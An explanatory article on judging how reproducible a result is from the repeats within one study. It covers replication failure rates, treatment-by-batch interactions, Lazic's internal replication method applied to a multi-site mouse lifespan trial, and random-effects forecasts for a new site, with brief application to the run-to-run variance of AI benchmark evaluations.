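# Estimating how reproducible an AI evaluation result is from the repeats it already contains

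## Why a study's own repeats carry information about its reproducibility

The reproducibility of a result is how closely it agrees with the results of measuring the same thing again with another team, at another site, with other equipment or at a later time. The direct way to assess it is to run the study again, but researchers seldom do because it is expensive and earns them little credit. Many studies, however, already contain repeats on a smaller scale. For example, a biologist may test a drug on cells on three separate days, or an AI developer may put the same language model through the same test five times. Repeating a comparison within one study is called internal replication, and the differences between the repeats give some idea of how stable the result is. Examining them requires no new data, but it is less clear how much they reveal about what another team would find.

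### How often results fail to repeat

In 1936, William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student", passed on the agricultural statistician Frank Yates's observation that the same fertiliser trial could give a statistically significant result (one too large to attribute comfortably to chance) in one year or field and "an equally significant result in the opposite direction" in another. *Internal Replication as a Tool for Evaluating Reproducibility in Preclinical Experiments* (Lazic, 2025) opens with this remark, which still applies.

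Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to repeat 274 claims from 164 papers. Their samples were large enough that the median attempt had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Counted by paper, 49.3% of the attempts gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, and another 9.7% gave a significant result in the opposite direction, as Yates had described. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats.

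Replication rates in laboratory biology are no better. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 high-impact papers. Of the 97 positive effects they could test for significance, 42 were significant in the original direction, 48 were null and 7 were significant in the opposite direction. If the repeats had been statistically consistent with the originals, about 87% should have succeeded. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen could not confirm 47 of 53 published findings on cancer and blood disease, according to *Statistical Perspectives on Reproducibility* (Simkus, Coolen-Maturi and colleagues, 2025). Amgen released very little about which studies failed or how it tested them, so its figure deserves less weight.

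The figure of "about half" depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to their data and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the new data with the old, so the original result counted toward its own confirmation. They had also chosen only positive findings to repeat, and the repeats would be expected to show somewhat smaller effects for that reason alone. A failed repeat does not refute the original result. The first result may have been a fluke, but the second team may instead have made a mistake, or the effect may depend on a condition that differed between the two studies without anyone noticing. Repeats inside a study have a chance of exposing only the last of these.

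Testing reproducibility with new experiments is slow. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments and finished 50. None of the 193 original descriptions was complete enough to work from without further questions, and for 32% of the experiments the original authors did not reply or gave no help. The process took 197 weeks on average and cost about $53,000 per experiment. AI researchers also have little incentive to repeat each other's work. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, reports that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell repeated the work in an AI paper, failed to match its results, and had her own paper rejected by a journal for lack of novelty.

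The project behind Tyner and colleagues' count began in 2019 as a search for AI systems that could quickly predict which studies hold up. According to Zimmer, the systems' predictions were better than chance but too inaccurate to rely on, while human experts correctly predicted about three-quarters of 132 replications. Even a rough indication of reproducibility would be useful if it were easy to get from a study's own data.

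### A larger sample and a repeated comparison

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a drug helps cells survive, using 20 treated dishes and 20 control dishes. It runs half of each group on Monday and half on Tuesday. On average, survival is 5.5 percentage points higher in the treated dishes. That average could come from a difference of 6 points on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, or from 11 points on Monday and none on Tuesday.

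The variance of a set of measurements is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The standard error of an estimate, such as a mean or a difference between two means, is the standard deviation it would show across repeated samples. Suppose dishes in the same group on the same day vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then the difference between the means of 10 treated and 10 control dishes has a standard error of 4 × √(2/10), or about 1.8 points, and the gap between Monday's and Tuesday's differences has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A gap of 1 point is well within that noise. A gap of 11 points is more than four standard errors, so something other than chance variation among the dishes must have changed between the two days.

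A calculation based only on the scatter among dishes doesn't account for this. It gives the overall 5.5 points a standard error of 1.3 in both cases, which makes both results look solid.

More dishes would not help either. With 100 per group, all on Monday, the standard error falls to about 0.6, but the laboratory has only learned more precisely what happens on that Monday. If the true effect itself varies from day to day with variance τ², and the laboratory runs n dishes per group on each of b days, then

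variance of the average effect = τ²/b + 2σ²/(bn)

where σ is the standard deviation among dishes. Raising n shrinks the second term as far as anyone likes. Only more days shrink the first.

Souto-Maior's *Extraordinarily corrupt or statistically commonplace* treats each experiment as having its own true effect, drawn from a distribution that all the experiments share. Disagreement between experiments is then ordinary, and one can estimate its size. Souto-Maior says the usual mistake is to assume one fixed true effect that every experiment measures with some sampling error, so that disagreement implies sloppiness, fraud or bad luck. In Souto-Maior's example, researchers bred populations for short or long sleep and tracked the activity of their genes over the generations. They ran the whole experiment twice, a few weeks apart. For some genes, activity rose over the generations in one repeat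 and fell in the other, which is Yates's reversal within a single project.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Monday and Tuesday in the example are two batches. A batch is a group of measurements that share a day, a litter of animals, a plate or a site, and that include both sides of the comparison. A replicate is one of several repeats of the same measurement or comparison within a study, such as one day's difference between treated and control. External replication is a new study that repeats the comparison, run by another team or by the same team after setting everything up again.

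When the size of the effect changes between batches, statisticians call this a treatment-by-batch interaction. A change that raises treated and control cells equally is not an interaction, because the difference between them stays the same. Yates and Cochran (1938), in *The analysis of groups of experiments*, warned that the standard analysis of a single experiment may need changing for trials spread over places and years, in part because such interactions are not uniform.

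Measurement science distinguishes three sets of conditions for repeating a measurement. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, covers replicate measurements over a short time with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Repeatability is how closely results agree under those conditions. JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* is the corresponding entry for agreement when the location and operators change. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* lists a middle case, intermediate precision, in which the location and procedure stay the same over a longer time but calibrations, operators or instruments may change. A cell experiment spread over several weeks in one laboratory is an example of intermediate precision. Its repeats vary more than back-to-back measurements and probably less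 than measurements from five laboratories.

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the international standard on the subject, models a single result as the sum of a general mean, a laboratory component, and a random error. The laboratory component and the random error each have a variance, called a variance component, and the two add. If the variance between laboratories is 9 and the variance between repeats within a laboratory is 4, single results from different laboratories have a variance of 13. Repeats in only one laboratory can estimate the variance of 4, but not the variance between laboratories.

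Simkus and colleagues find no agreed definition of reproducibility and sort the existing ones into five types, according to whether the data, the team or the method changes. They exclude the metrological sense used here because, they argue, it treats all measurements alike, whereas a discussion of reproducibility needs an original study whose conclusion either holds up or does not. The objection is fair, since the spread of a set of results is not the same as the verdict "it replicated". But that verdict depends on where one puts the threshold, as the thirteen criteria showed, while repeats can estimate the spread directly. Simkus and colleagues also treat reproducibility as a prediction that one can make from the original experiment alone.

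### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is like a school examination. It uses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks called items, such as 200 mathematics problems or 200 bugs to fix in computer programs. The evaluator gives each item to the model and scores the response, for example by comparing a number with an answer key, running automatic checks on code, or using a second model to judge the answer. The published score is usually the percentage of items the model got right.

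A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The sampling temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely one, and higher temperatures give the others a greater chance. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should in principle lead to the same picks. A run is one complete pass over all the items under fixed settings.

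A piece of software called the harness presents each task to the model, supplies any tools the model may use (such as a web browser or a place to run code), sets limits on time and length, and collects the answers. Whoever runs the evaluation must also choose how to word the instructions. A prompt variant is a rewording meant to leave the task unchanged, such as "Give only the final number" in place of "Reply with a number and nothing else".

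The same model can score differently on two runs for several reasons. At any temperature above zero, the model samples tokens at random, and one different token early in a long solution can change the rest of it. Even at temperature zero, rounding in the computation can vary with the type of chip and the number of requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. A judge model may also grade the same answer differently each time, and a company that hosts the model may change its software without notice.

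How much a score varies between runs depends on how consistently the model answers each item. Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 items right, or 70%. If it always solves the same 140 and always fails the other 60, every run scores exactly 70% and the run-to-run variance is zero. If it instead has an independent 70% chance on each item, runs scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. A single run cannot distinguish these cases. Even the perfectly consistent model's score would vary across fresh sets of 200 similar items, with the same standard deviation of 3.2 points, because it always solves some items and always fails others (between-item variance).

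### The argument and its premises

The case for reading reproducibility off a study's own repeats, whether in cells or in language models, runs like this:

1. Each replicate repeats the whole comparison.
2. The replicates are independent of one another.
3. They come from the same range of conditions as a future repeat would.
4. There are enough of them.
5. The researchers have dropped none of them.

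If all five hold, the spread of the replicates estimates the reproducibility of the result.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the study's design. A laboratory that runs every treated dish on Monday and every control dish on Tuesday cannot separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the day, however many dishes it uses. Similarly, an evaluator who tests an old model in March and a new one in June, after an update to the harness, cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the update.

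Repeats are often less independent than they look. Gosset (1908) warned in *The Probable Error of a Mean* that a standard deviation estimated from routine duplicates is "nearly always too low", because conditions drift slowly and successive experiments resemble each other. He had checked his own formulas on 750 samples of four, dealt from 3,000 thoroughly shuffled cards bearing the heights and finger lengths of criminals. Laboratory experiments run on successive days are not shuffled in this way, and they may share a stock of cells, a bottle of reagent or a technician.

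Most of the disagreement is likely to be over the third premise. Gosset regarded any experiment as one member of a "population" of experiments that might be performed under the same conditions, and a series of experiments as a sample from that population. The conclusions a sample can support depend on what counts as "the same conditions." Repeating an experiment on two days in one laboratory samples the variation between days there, but not the effect of another laboratory's incubators or staff. Lazic, who proposes internal replication as a routine check in biology, concedes that it cannot show what will happen when other researchers try to replicate a result. He claims only that results which are unstable within a study will plausibly fail more often outside it. This is an empirical claim, and testing it requires data from other laboratories.

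Selective reporting is harder to notice. Souto-Maior says biomedical researchers commonly repeat an experiment and pool the new data only if they improve the result, and lists discarding whole replicates without justification among the field's bad habits. The remaining replicates agree with each other because researchers selected them for agreement.

Shared materials, a narrow range of conditions and discarded repeats all tend to make the spread too small. A large spread within a study is therefore evidence of poor reproducibility even when these problems are present, while a small spread is evidence of good reproducibility only to the extent that they are absent. With too few replicates, the estimate can be either too large or too small. Gosset calculated that, given only two observations, there is a 50% chance that the true mean lies between them. The spread is even more uncertain. Studies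 commonly have three repeats, and if these are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it.

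## Internal replication in biology experiments

Lazic proposes that biologists routinely report how much the effect of a treatment varied between the batches of an experiment. Experiments are often split into batches because surgery and behavioural tests can take too long to finish in a day, or because a rodent study needs several litters to get enough animals. A batch can also be a cage, an incubator or a measuring instrument. Researchers tend to treat differences between batches as a nuisance and adjust for them without reporting them.

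Lazic compares the method to cross-validation in machine learning, in which a developer repeatedly trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. This check is weaker than a test on new data because the training and test data come from the same source, but it still catches some models that will perform poorly on new data.

### Six types of internal replication

Lazic sorts designs by whether the batches are fully or only partly independent of one another, and by their timing.

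| Timing | Fully independent batches | Partly independent batches |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential (one after another) | A laboratory runs a cell-culture experiment three to five times, starting afresh each time | The same runs share stock cells, growth medium or reagents; or 20 animals live together and the researcher tests half of them on each of two days |
| Staggered (overlapping) | Two researchers at different institutions each run half the samples of an 11-day experiment, starting a day apart | One researcher operates on half the mice on day 1 and half on day 2, and tests each half ten days after its surgery |
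| Parallel (at the same time) | Several laboratories follow the same protocol | One experiment uses several litters, with animals from each litter in every treatment group |

Independence between runs matters more than their timing. Lazic concedes that when two researchers work at different institutions, it makes no practical difference whether their runs overlap in time. Sharing materials does matter, because it hides the variation between, for example, different stocks of cells.

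The classification also doesn't distinguish three fresh runs by one technician from three runs in three countries. Both count as fully independent, so a reader needs to know what changed between batches as well as the design's type.

Whatever the type, every treatment must be present in every batch so that its effect can be estimated within each batch. Lazic also advises making batches as independent as possible and equal in size, since equal sizes let the analysis divide the variation cleanly among its sources. Each combination of treatment and batch also needs at least two genuine replicates. With only one treated and one control dish per day, an unusual difference on Tuesday could mean that the treatment effect differed that day or that one dish was odd, and the data cannot distinguish the two. The standard model for that design, as a University of New Hampshire course text presents it,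 therefore has no separate interaction term.

A laboratory may choose to split an experiment even when it could run everything at once. In *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population*, von Kortzfleisch, Karp and colleagues (2020) divided an animal experiment into "mini-experiments" a few weeks apart. Lazic does not strictly count this as internal replication, because it requires changing the design, but the same analysis applies.

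### What counts as N

Biologists often miscount genuine replicates. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of testing whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing five male and five female brains once each gives ten measurements. Weighing one male and one female brain five times each also gives ten, but the sample contains only one mouse of each sex. Counting repeated measurements toward the sample size, N, is called pseudoreplication. It makes the standard error too small and the evidence look stronger than it is.

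Lazic and colleagues define N as the number of experimental units. The researcher must assign these units to treatments randomly and independently and treat each one separately, and the units must not influence one another. When the researcher treats a pregnant animal, her pups meet none of these criteria because they enter the treatment group together, receive the drug together and compete in the womb. The correct N is the number of mothers. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 papers from 2011 to 2016 that used this design and found that 22% used the correct N, 46% did not, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

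The choice of unit is less clear-cut for cell cultures. Cells in the same well (one of the small hollows in a laboratory plate) share a dose and exchange signals, so the well is the smallest possible unit. A researcher who randomly assigns wells to treatments on a single day can count wells. But cell experiments are sensitive to details that change each time they are set up, and adding wells on the same day doesn't measure that variation. Laboratories therefore usually repeat the whole procedure on several days, average the wells within each day and take the number of days as N. Lazic and colleagues regard the choice of unit as a scientific judgement that depends on what the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and they accept that opinions may differ.

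They explain the point further in a reply to a critic, *Training in experimental design and statistics is essential* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018). If a researcher switches one mouse between two conditions many times in random order, the measurements can validly test whether the treatment affects that mouse, but N is 1 for a claim about mice in general. Similarly, an experiment on hundreds of mice at three sites has an N in the hundreds for a question about those three sites, but an N of 3 for a question about sites in general.

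### Batch shifts and changes in the effect

Lazic's model for all six types is

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + (τβ)_ij + ε_ijk

Here y_ijk is the measurement on the k-th animal or dish that received treatment i in batch j. The overall mean is μ, τ_i is the effect of the treatment, β_j is the general level of the batch, (τβ)_ij is the treatment-by-batch interaction, and ε_ijk is random error with standard deviation σ. Subtracting the control average from the treated average within batch j gives

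difference in batch j = (τ_treated − τ_control) + [(τβ)_treated,j − (τβ)_control,j] + error

The batch term β_j has dropped out because it was the same for both groups, so a batch shift is harmless. The interaction term remains. Many laboratory readings, such as the brightness of a fluorescent dye, are in arbitrary units anyway, and Lazic calls average differences between batches in such data "expected and uninteresting".

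A drug might raise cell survival from 60% in control dishes to 71% in treated dishes on Monday, but have no effect on Tuesday, when survival is 70% in both. Averaged over the two groups, survival is 4.5 points higher on Tuesday, which is the batch shift. The drug's average effect is 5.5 points, which matches neither day because the interaction between drug and batch adds 5.5 points on Monday and subtracts 5.5 on Tuesday. Lazic does not take such a change as a sign of incompetence, since researchers rarely know every factor that affects a biological system.

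Whether a treatment and a session appear to interact can depend on the scale. *Factor correction as a tool to eliminate between-session variation in replicate experiments* (Ruijter, Thygesen and colleagues, 2006) measured the activity of eight DNA constructs in six sessions. Readings for the same construct varied up to 30-fold between sessions, but the ratios between constructs stayed much the same. If a treatment doubles a reading of 100 in one session and a reading of 1,000 in another, its effect is 100 units in the first and 1,000 in the second, which is a large interaction. On a logarithmic scale the two effects are equal, so there is no interaction. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the one on which the sessions agree.

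### How normalising hides the evidence

Researchers often correct for large batch shifts by dividing every value by the average of that batch's controls, so that the control always equals 100%. Lazic objects that this removes information about the variability between batches, though an interaction between treatment and batch can survive the division. If a treatment doubles the reading on Monday and does nothing on Tuesday, the normalised treated values are 200% and 100%. But the original control values are lost, so readers can't tell whether the treated or the control group changed. Researchers also usually normalise so that they can pool the batches, and after pooling, nobody can tell which batch each value came from.

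Normalising also adds error. Ruijter and colleagues point out that it removes all variation from the control condition and passes the control's measurement error into every other condition. If Monday's control average is too low, all of Monday's treated values come out too high, which looks like a change in the effect.

Koyama and Zhao, in *Failed "Normalization"*, simulated how often normalising to a control produces a false difference between treatments. They compared two treatments, each with its own control group, when the true ratio of treated to control was the same for both. With three control and ten treated samples per treatment, all equally scattered, a test on the normalised values found a false difference in 58% of simulations instead of the intended 5%. A test for an interaction in the original data did so in 9.5%. With 100 control and 200 treated samples, the rate fell to 5%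 for the interaction test but only to 51% for the test on normalised values. A simpler explanation than the one Koyama and Zhao give, which is the odd distribution of ratios, is that larger groups shrink the control error, which the test leaves out, by about as much as the error it includes, so the relative size of the two hardly changes.

Other corrections can remove more. Some researchers standardise, subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With one treated and one control value per batch, the standardised values are always 0.71 and −0.71, whether the treatment raised the reading by 1% or tenfold. Ruijter and colleagues prefer to estimate one multiplier for each session from all the conditions in it. In their data, five of seven constructs then differed significantly from the reference construct, compared with two after normalising and none in the raw data.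 However, their method assumes that every condition has the same relative effect in every session and counts any departure as error, so it is suitable for detecting an average difference but not for measuring how stable that difference is.

Researchers can test for the interaction before normalising, usually with analysis of variance, which divides the total squared variation among treatment, batch, interaction and error. Dividing each share by its degrees of freedom (the number of independent comparisons behind it) gives a mean square. The ratio of two mean squares is called F, and an F well above 1 suggests more variation than chance would produce.

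*2,4-Diaminothieno[3,2-d]pyrimidines, a new class of anthelmintic* tested a compound against whipworm in two batches of mice, one with 5 treated and 5 control mice and the other with 9 of each. Both treated and control mice had fewer worms in the smaller batch (F = 10.96, p = 0.003). The compound had a significant effect (F = 8.52, p = 0.008), and the interaction between compound and batch was not significant (F = 0.30, p = 0.59). After these tests, the researchers divided the worm numbers by each batch's control mean.

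A p-value of 0.59 does not show that the effect was stable. The published F values give a 95% confidence interval for the gap between the effects in the two batches that extends to almost twice the average effect, so the compound may have worked much better in one batch than in the other. With two equal batches, the standard error of the gap is always twice that of the average effect. Detecting a gap as large as the effect therefore takes four times as many animals as detecting the effect, and an experiment just large enough to find an effect will usually miss even a serious interaction between treatment and batch.

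### The lifespans of 438 mice

Lazic demonstrates the method on 438 male mice from the Interventions Testing Program of the US National Institute on Aging. The programme runs the same protocol in parallel at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio. Some of the mice ate food containing 17-alpha-estradiol, a form of oestrogen that binds only weakly to oestrogen receptors, and the rest ate the control diet. The experiment ran until every mouse had died. Lazic's analysis of the lifespans, in days, gives:

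| Source of variation | Mean square | Degrees of freedom | F against error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 533,121 | 1 | 9.4 | 0.002 |
| Treatment by site | 212,912 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.024 |
| Site | 1,199,684 | 2 | 21.2 | <0.001 |
| Error | 56,562 | 432 | | |

The error mean square corresponds to a standard deviation of 238 days among mice with the same treatment at the same site. The treatment effect averaged over the three sites is clear despite that scatter. The effect also varied between sites by more than chance would easily explain. Lazic found no effect at the Jackson Laboratory and a large one in Texas, and he concludes that the effect is not reproducible across sites. A p-value of 0.024 is only moderate evidence for that, though the differences between sites are large enough to matter.

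Lazic's printed formula for the error degrees of freedom, N − 1 − (t − 1)(b − 1) for t treatments and b batches, would give 435 because it leaves out one degree of freedom for treatment and two for site. The table has the correct value, 432, which is the 438 mice minus the six combinations of treatment and site. The error makes no practical difference to the p-values.

A bigger problem is that Lazic seems to cite the wrong source for the data. The cited article, by Harrison and others (2009), is about a different drug, rapamycin, which *Longevity, aging and rapamycin* describes as the programme's first to extend maximum lifespan in both sexes. The data more likely come from Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2013), *Acarbose, 17-α-estradiol, and nordihydroguaiaretic acid extend mouse lifespan preferentially in males*, whose mice are labelled "Cohort 2009". As in Lazic's account, the overall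 p-value for males is 0.002 and the benefit was concentrated in Texas, but treatment started at 10 months of age rather than 9. A later trial of the drug, reported by Strong, Miller and colleagues (2016) in *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist*, also had 438 males, but its results by site do not fit Lazic's description.

The original lifespans suggest where the interaction came from.

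| Site | Median lifespan, control males (days) | Median lifespan, treated males (days) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson Laboratory | 807 | 828 | 3% |
| Michigan | 925 | 949 | 3% |
| Texas | 704 | 900 | 28% |

Treated males in Texas lived about as long as untreated males in Michigan. Lifespans differed between the sites much more among control mice than among treated mice, so the drug may have offset something that was shortening lives in Texas without slowing ageing in general. Harrison and colleagues could not rule out this kind of explanation for the drugs they tested, and they could not test it because they did not know why control males lived longer in Michigan. Many males in Texas and at the Jackson Laboratory died early, probably of a urinary disorder, and leaving out all males that died before 600 days reduced the drug's overall benefit from 12% to 5%. Readers could not have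 seen any of this if the researchers had published only lifespans normalised to each site's controls (103%, 103% and 128%). Harrison and colleagues judged the evidence for an effect on ageing inconclusive because of the differences between sites, but they did not formally test the interaction between drug and site.

### Testing the average effect against its variation

Lazic also reports a stricter test of the treatment, which divides the treatment mean square by the interaction mean square instead of the error mean square. For the mice, this gives F = 533,121 / 212,912 = 2.5 on 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.254. The treatment effect is therefore no longer significant, whereas the test using the error mean square gave p = 0.002.

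The stricter test allows for the fact that three sites can favour a drug by luck even if its average effect over all possible sites is zero. If that average is zero, both mean squares reflect the same two sources of variation, the scatter among mice and the variation of the effect between sites, so their ratio should be around 1. A much larger ratio means that the average effect is larger than variation between sites would readily explain.

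The interaction test, by contrast, shows only whether the effect varied among the sites in the study. Suppose a very large trial found that a drug added 100, 120 and 140 days at its three sites. The interaction could be highly significant, because with so many mice even a 20-day gap would be clear. The stricter test would also be significant (p = 0.009), because the differences between sites are small compared with the effect at each site. The effect would vary in size but be consistent in direction. For the 17-alpha-estradiol data, the interaction test gives evidence that the sites differed, but the stricter test leaves open whether the drug would help on average across sites in general.

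The stricter test has so little power that it leaves many results undecided. To reach p < 0.05, F must exceed 161 with two batches, 18.5 with three, 7.7 with five and 5.1 with ten. In the earlier cell experiment, the drug's effect looked entirely stable when it added 6 points on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, but the test gives that version an F of 121 and a p-value of 0.058. More dishes per day would barely help, since N is now the number of days. Lazic accepts that a significant result from the test is strong evidence for the treatment, but a non-significant one is not evidence against it. He expects it to be of limited value to anyone except the researchers who ran the experiment.

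Choosing the test before seeing the data avoids two problems with applying the stricter test only when the interaction is significant. Lazic warns that this practice makes the p-value harder to interpret. The stricter test divides by the interaction mean square, so selecting experiments in which that mean square is large pushes F down. In a study like the one on mice, if the drug did nothing at any site, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would do so less than once in a million. The opposite error, too many false positives, is more worrying. A researcher who falls back on the ordinary test whenever the interaction is not significant will often do so because the experiment was too small to detect it.

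The choice depends on whether batches are treated as fixed effects, which are conditions of interest in themselves, or random effects, which are a sample from a wider range of conditions. Lazic prefers to treat batches as fixed because experiments commonly have only three to five, too few to estimate the variance between them well, and because fixed effects need no assumption about how batches are distributed. He also argues that internal replication concerns only the batches in the experiment. The 2018 reply similarly argues that laboratory work in general seldom involves sampling from a population, and that random assignment justifies the tests.

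*A multi-batch design to deliver robust estimates of efficacy* (Karp, Wilson and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper that Lazic co-wrote, recommends the opposite. The researchers studied cancer treatments in mice and wanted conclusions that did not depend on subtle changes in the environment, so they favoured a random-effects analysis, which compares the treatment effect with both its variation between batches and the variation among animals. In their simulations with three batches, this analysis lost power as the treatment effect varied more between batches, which they considered appropriate for a test meant to identify results that will replicate.

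Both analyses kept false positives at about 5% in those simulations, but only because the treatment had no effect in any batch. If the treatment helped at some sites and harmed at others, with an average effect of zero and as much variation between sites as the mouse table suggests, the ordinary test would report a significant average effect about 31% of the time. A random-effects analysis is therefore better for judging whether a result will hold elsewhere, even though three batches give a poor estimate. It can also use the table's mean squares to forecast the effect at a fourth site.

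Karp and colleagues recommend at least three batches, with at least three animals per group in each, and advise adding batches before adding animals to each batch where possible. They calculate that for their most variable tumour model, three batches of 12 mice would be enough, 36 in all. A conventional single-batch experiment would need 28 mice, or 84 if the laboratory ran it three times to check the result. The multi-batch design therefore uses 57% fewer mice if the laboratory would have run the experiment three times, but it uses eight more and takes longer if the laboratory would have stopped after the first.

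## From the spread between batches to a forecast for a new site

In the trial of 17-alpha-estradiol, male mice in Texas benefited far more from the drug than those at the other two sites. The mean squares in Lazic's table are enough to forecast the result at a fourth site, provided it is comparable with the first three, but the forecast is very imprecise because it is based on only three sites.

### Fixed or random batches

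If the sites are fixed effects, as Lazic prefers, the uncertainty in the average effect comes only from the scatter among mice. With about 219 mice in each group across the three sites, the standard error is √(2 × 56,562 / 219), or about 23 days. The average effect is about 70 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 to 114 days.

This interval supports the conclusion that the drug lengthened lives on average at the Jackson Laboratory, Michigan and Texas. It would also be a reasonable guide to a second trial at the same three sites if nothing there had changed. It gives no guidance about a fourth site, because the fixed-effects model contains only three.

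If the sites are random effects, we estimate the average of the wider distribution from which their true effects come. As in the stricter test, the interaction mean square replaces the error mean square, and the standard error rises to √(2 × 212,912 / 219), or about 44 days. Because the standard error is now based on three site effects instead of 438 mice, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 before. The estimate is still 70 days, but the interval runs from −120 to +260 days, so the average benefit across sites of this kind could be zero.

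Lazic partly departs from the fixed interpretation. He disclaims any inference about future batches, but he also writes that "consistent results are more likely to generalise", which is a claim about future batches. Only the random-effects model can quantify that claim.

The model can treat the three institutions as a random sample, even though nobody chose them by lot, if they are exchangeable. This means that before seeing the results, a researcher could swap the sites' labels without changing what to expect of each. De Finetti's theorem justifies this treatment by showing that exchangeable observations behave like independent draws from a common distribution. Simkus and colleagues point out that nobody can verify exchangeability, so statisticians assume it on the advice of people who know the field. The assumption is plausible for a fourth institution that follows the same protocol with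 the same stock of mice, but not for a laboratory that uses a different strain or dose.

A published finding and its later repeat may not be exchangeable even when the laboratories are. Simkus and colleagues cite the statistician Leonhard Held, who rejects the assumption of exchangeability because replicators set out to challenge the original result, so the two studies play different roles. Publication also makes the studies differ, because if a trial attracts attention for its significant result, its estimate will tend to be too high, and so will a forecast centred on it.

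### Estimating how much the true effect varies

Let d_j be the difference between treated and control mice measured at site j. It has three parts:

d_j = δ + u_j + e_j

Here δ is the average effect over all sites, u_j is the true effect at site j minus that average, and e_j is the error from testing a limited number of mice. The variance of u_j is τ², as in the earlier formula for a drug tested on several days. With n mice in each cell (one treatment at one site), the variance of e_j is 2σ²/n, so the variance of the measured effects between sites is τ² + 2σ²/n.

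When there are two treatments and the cells are equal in size, the interaction mean square is n/2 times the sample variance of the measured effects. Its expected value is therefore

(n/2) × (τ² + 2σ²/n) = σ² + nτ²/2

The error mean square estimates σ² alone. Subtracting it and dividing by n gives the estimator:

interaction variance = (interaction mean square − error mean square) / n

This is the variance of a single cell's departure, and it equals τ²/2. A treatment effect is the difference between two cells, so its variance is twice as large.

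Lazic's table does not give the size of each cell. If all six were equal, each would have 438/6 = 73 mice. The interaction variance would then be (212,912 − 56,562)/73, or about 2,142, which makes τ² about 4,284 and τ about 65 days. The treatment mean square, 533,121, would be 438/4 = 109.5 times the square of the average effect, so the average effect would be √(533,121/109.5), or about 70 days. The assumption of equal cells matters little here. If every control group had been twice as large as the treated group, the same table would give an average effect of 74 days and a τ of 69.

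The true effect therefore seems to vary between sites by almost as much as its average size. Each site ran the trial only once, so this variation includes the effects of anything specific to that site in that year, such as an infection in the animal house. It excludes the effects of anything all three sites shared, such as the protocol.

The estimator can give a negative number, because the interaction mean square can fall below the error mean square by chance. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, but a zero doesn't prove stability. If the true standard deviation between sites were 65 days, three sites of this size would produce an estimate of zero or less about 23% of the time, and ten sites less than 2% of the time.

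### The forecast for a fourth site

A fourth site's measured effect could differ from the average of 70 days because its true effect differs from the average, because it tests a limited number of mice, or because the average itself is uncertain. For a site with 73 mice per group, the first two sources contribute a variance of τ² + 2σ²/n. With τ² taken as zero, this is 2 × 212,912/73, or about 5,833. The uncertainty in the average adds a third of that, which brings the total variance to about 7,778 and the standard deviation to about 88 days.

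The 95% prediction interval is 70 ± 4.3 × 88, or about −310 to +450 days. A new site could find that the drug greatly lengthened or greatly shortened lives without contradicting the first trial. Based on the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, the chance that the new site measures a positive effect is about 74%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

If the effect were the same everywhere, the interval for the new site would be only −20 to +160 days, and the chance of a positive effect would be 94%. Even an unlimited number of mice at the fourth site would narrow the wider interval only slightly, to roughly −270 to +410 days, because most of the uncertainty is about how sites differ.

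Adding sites to the original trial would have helped far more. The figures below assume that a larger trial, with 73 mice per cell, had found the same average effect and the same mean squares for interaction and error.

| Sites in the original trial | 95% interval for the effect at a new site (days) | Chance of a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −310 to +450 | 74% |
| 5 | −160 to +300 | 77% |
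| 10 | −110 to +250 | 80% |
| Unlimited | −80 to +220 | 82% |

With more sites, the interval shrinks quickly at first, but the chance of a positive effect at a new site never exceeds 82%. The remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between sites and from sampling error at the new site. Adding sites makes the estimate of those differences more precise but doesn't remove them.

The calculation also assumes that the site effects are normally distributed, and three sites are too few to test that. In the trial that is probably the source of Lazic's data, median lifespan rose by 21, 24 and 196 days. These figures could come from a wide normal distribution, or from a drug that adds about three weeks at most sites and much more where something is killing the control mice early. In the second case, a researcher at a fourth site should first find out how long untreated males live there. The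 sites are then no longer exchangeable, and the forecast should depend most on those where control mice live about as long.

### How little three sites reveal

The forecast depends heavily on τ, and our estimate of τ, 65 days, is very uncertain. The interaction sum of squares is 425,825 on 2 degrees of freedom. Dividing it by the upper and lower 2.5% points of the chi-squared distribution, 7.38 and 0.051, gives a 95% interval for the expected interaction mean square of about 57,700 to 8.4 million. Subtracting the error mean square and converting as before gives a 95% interval for τ of about 6 to 480 days.

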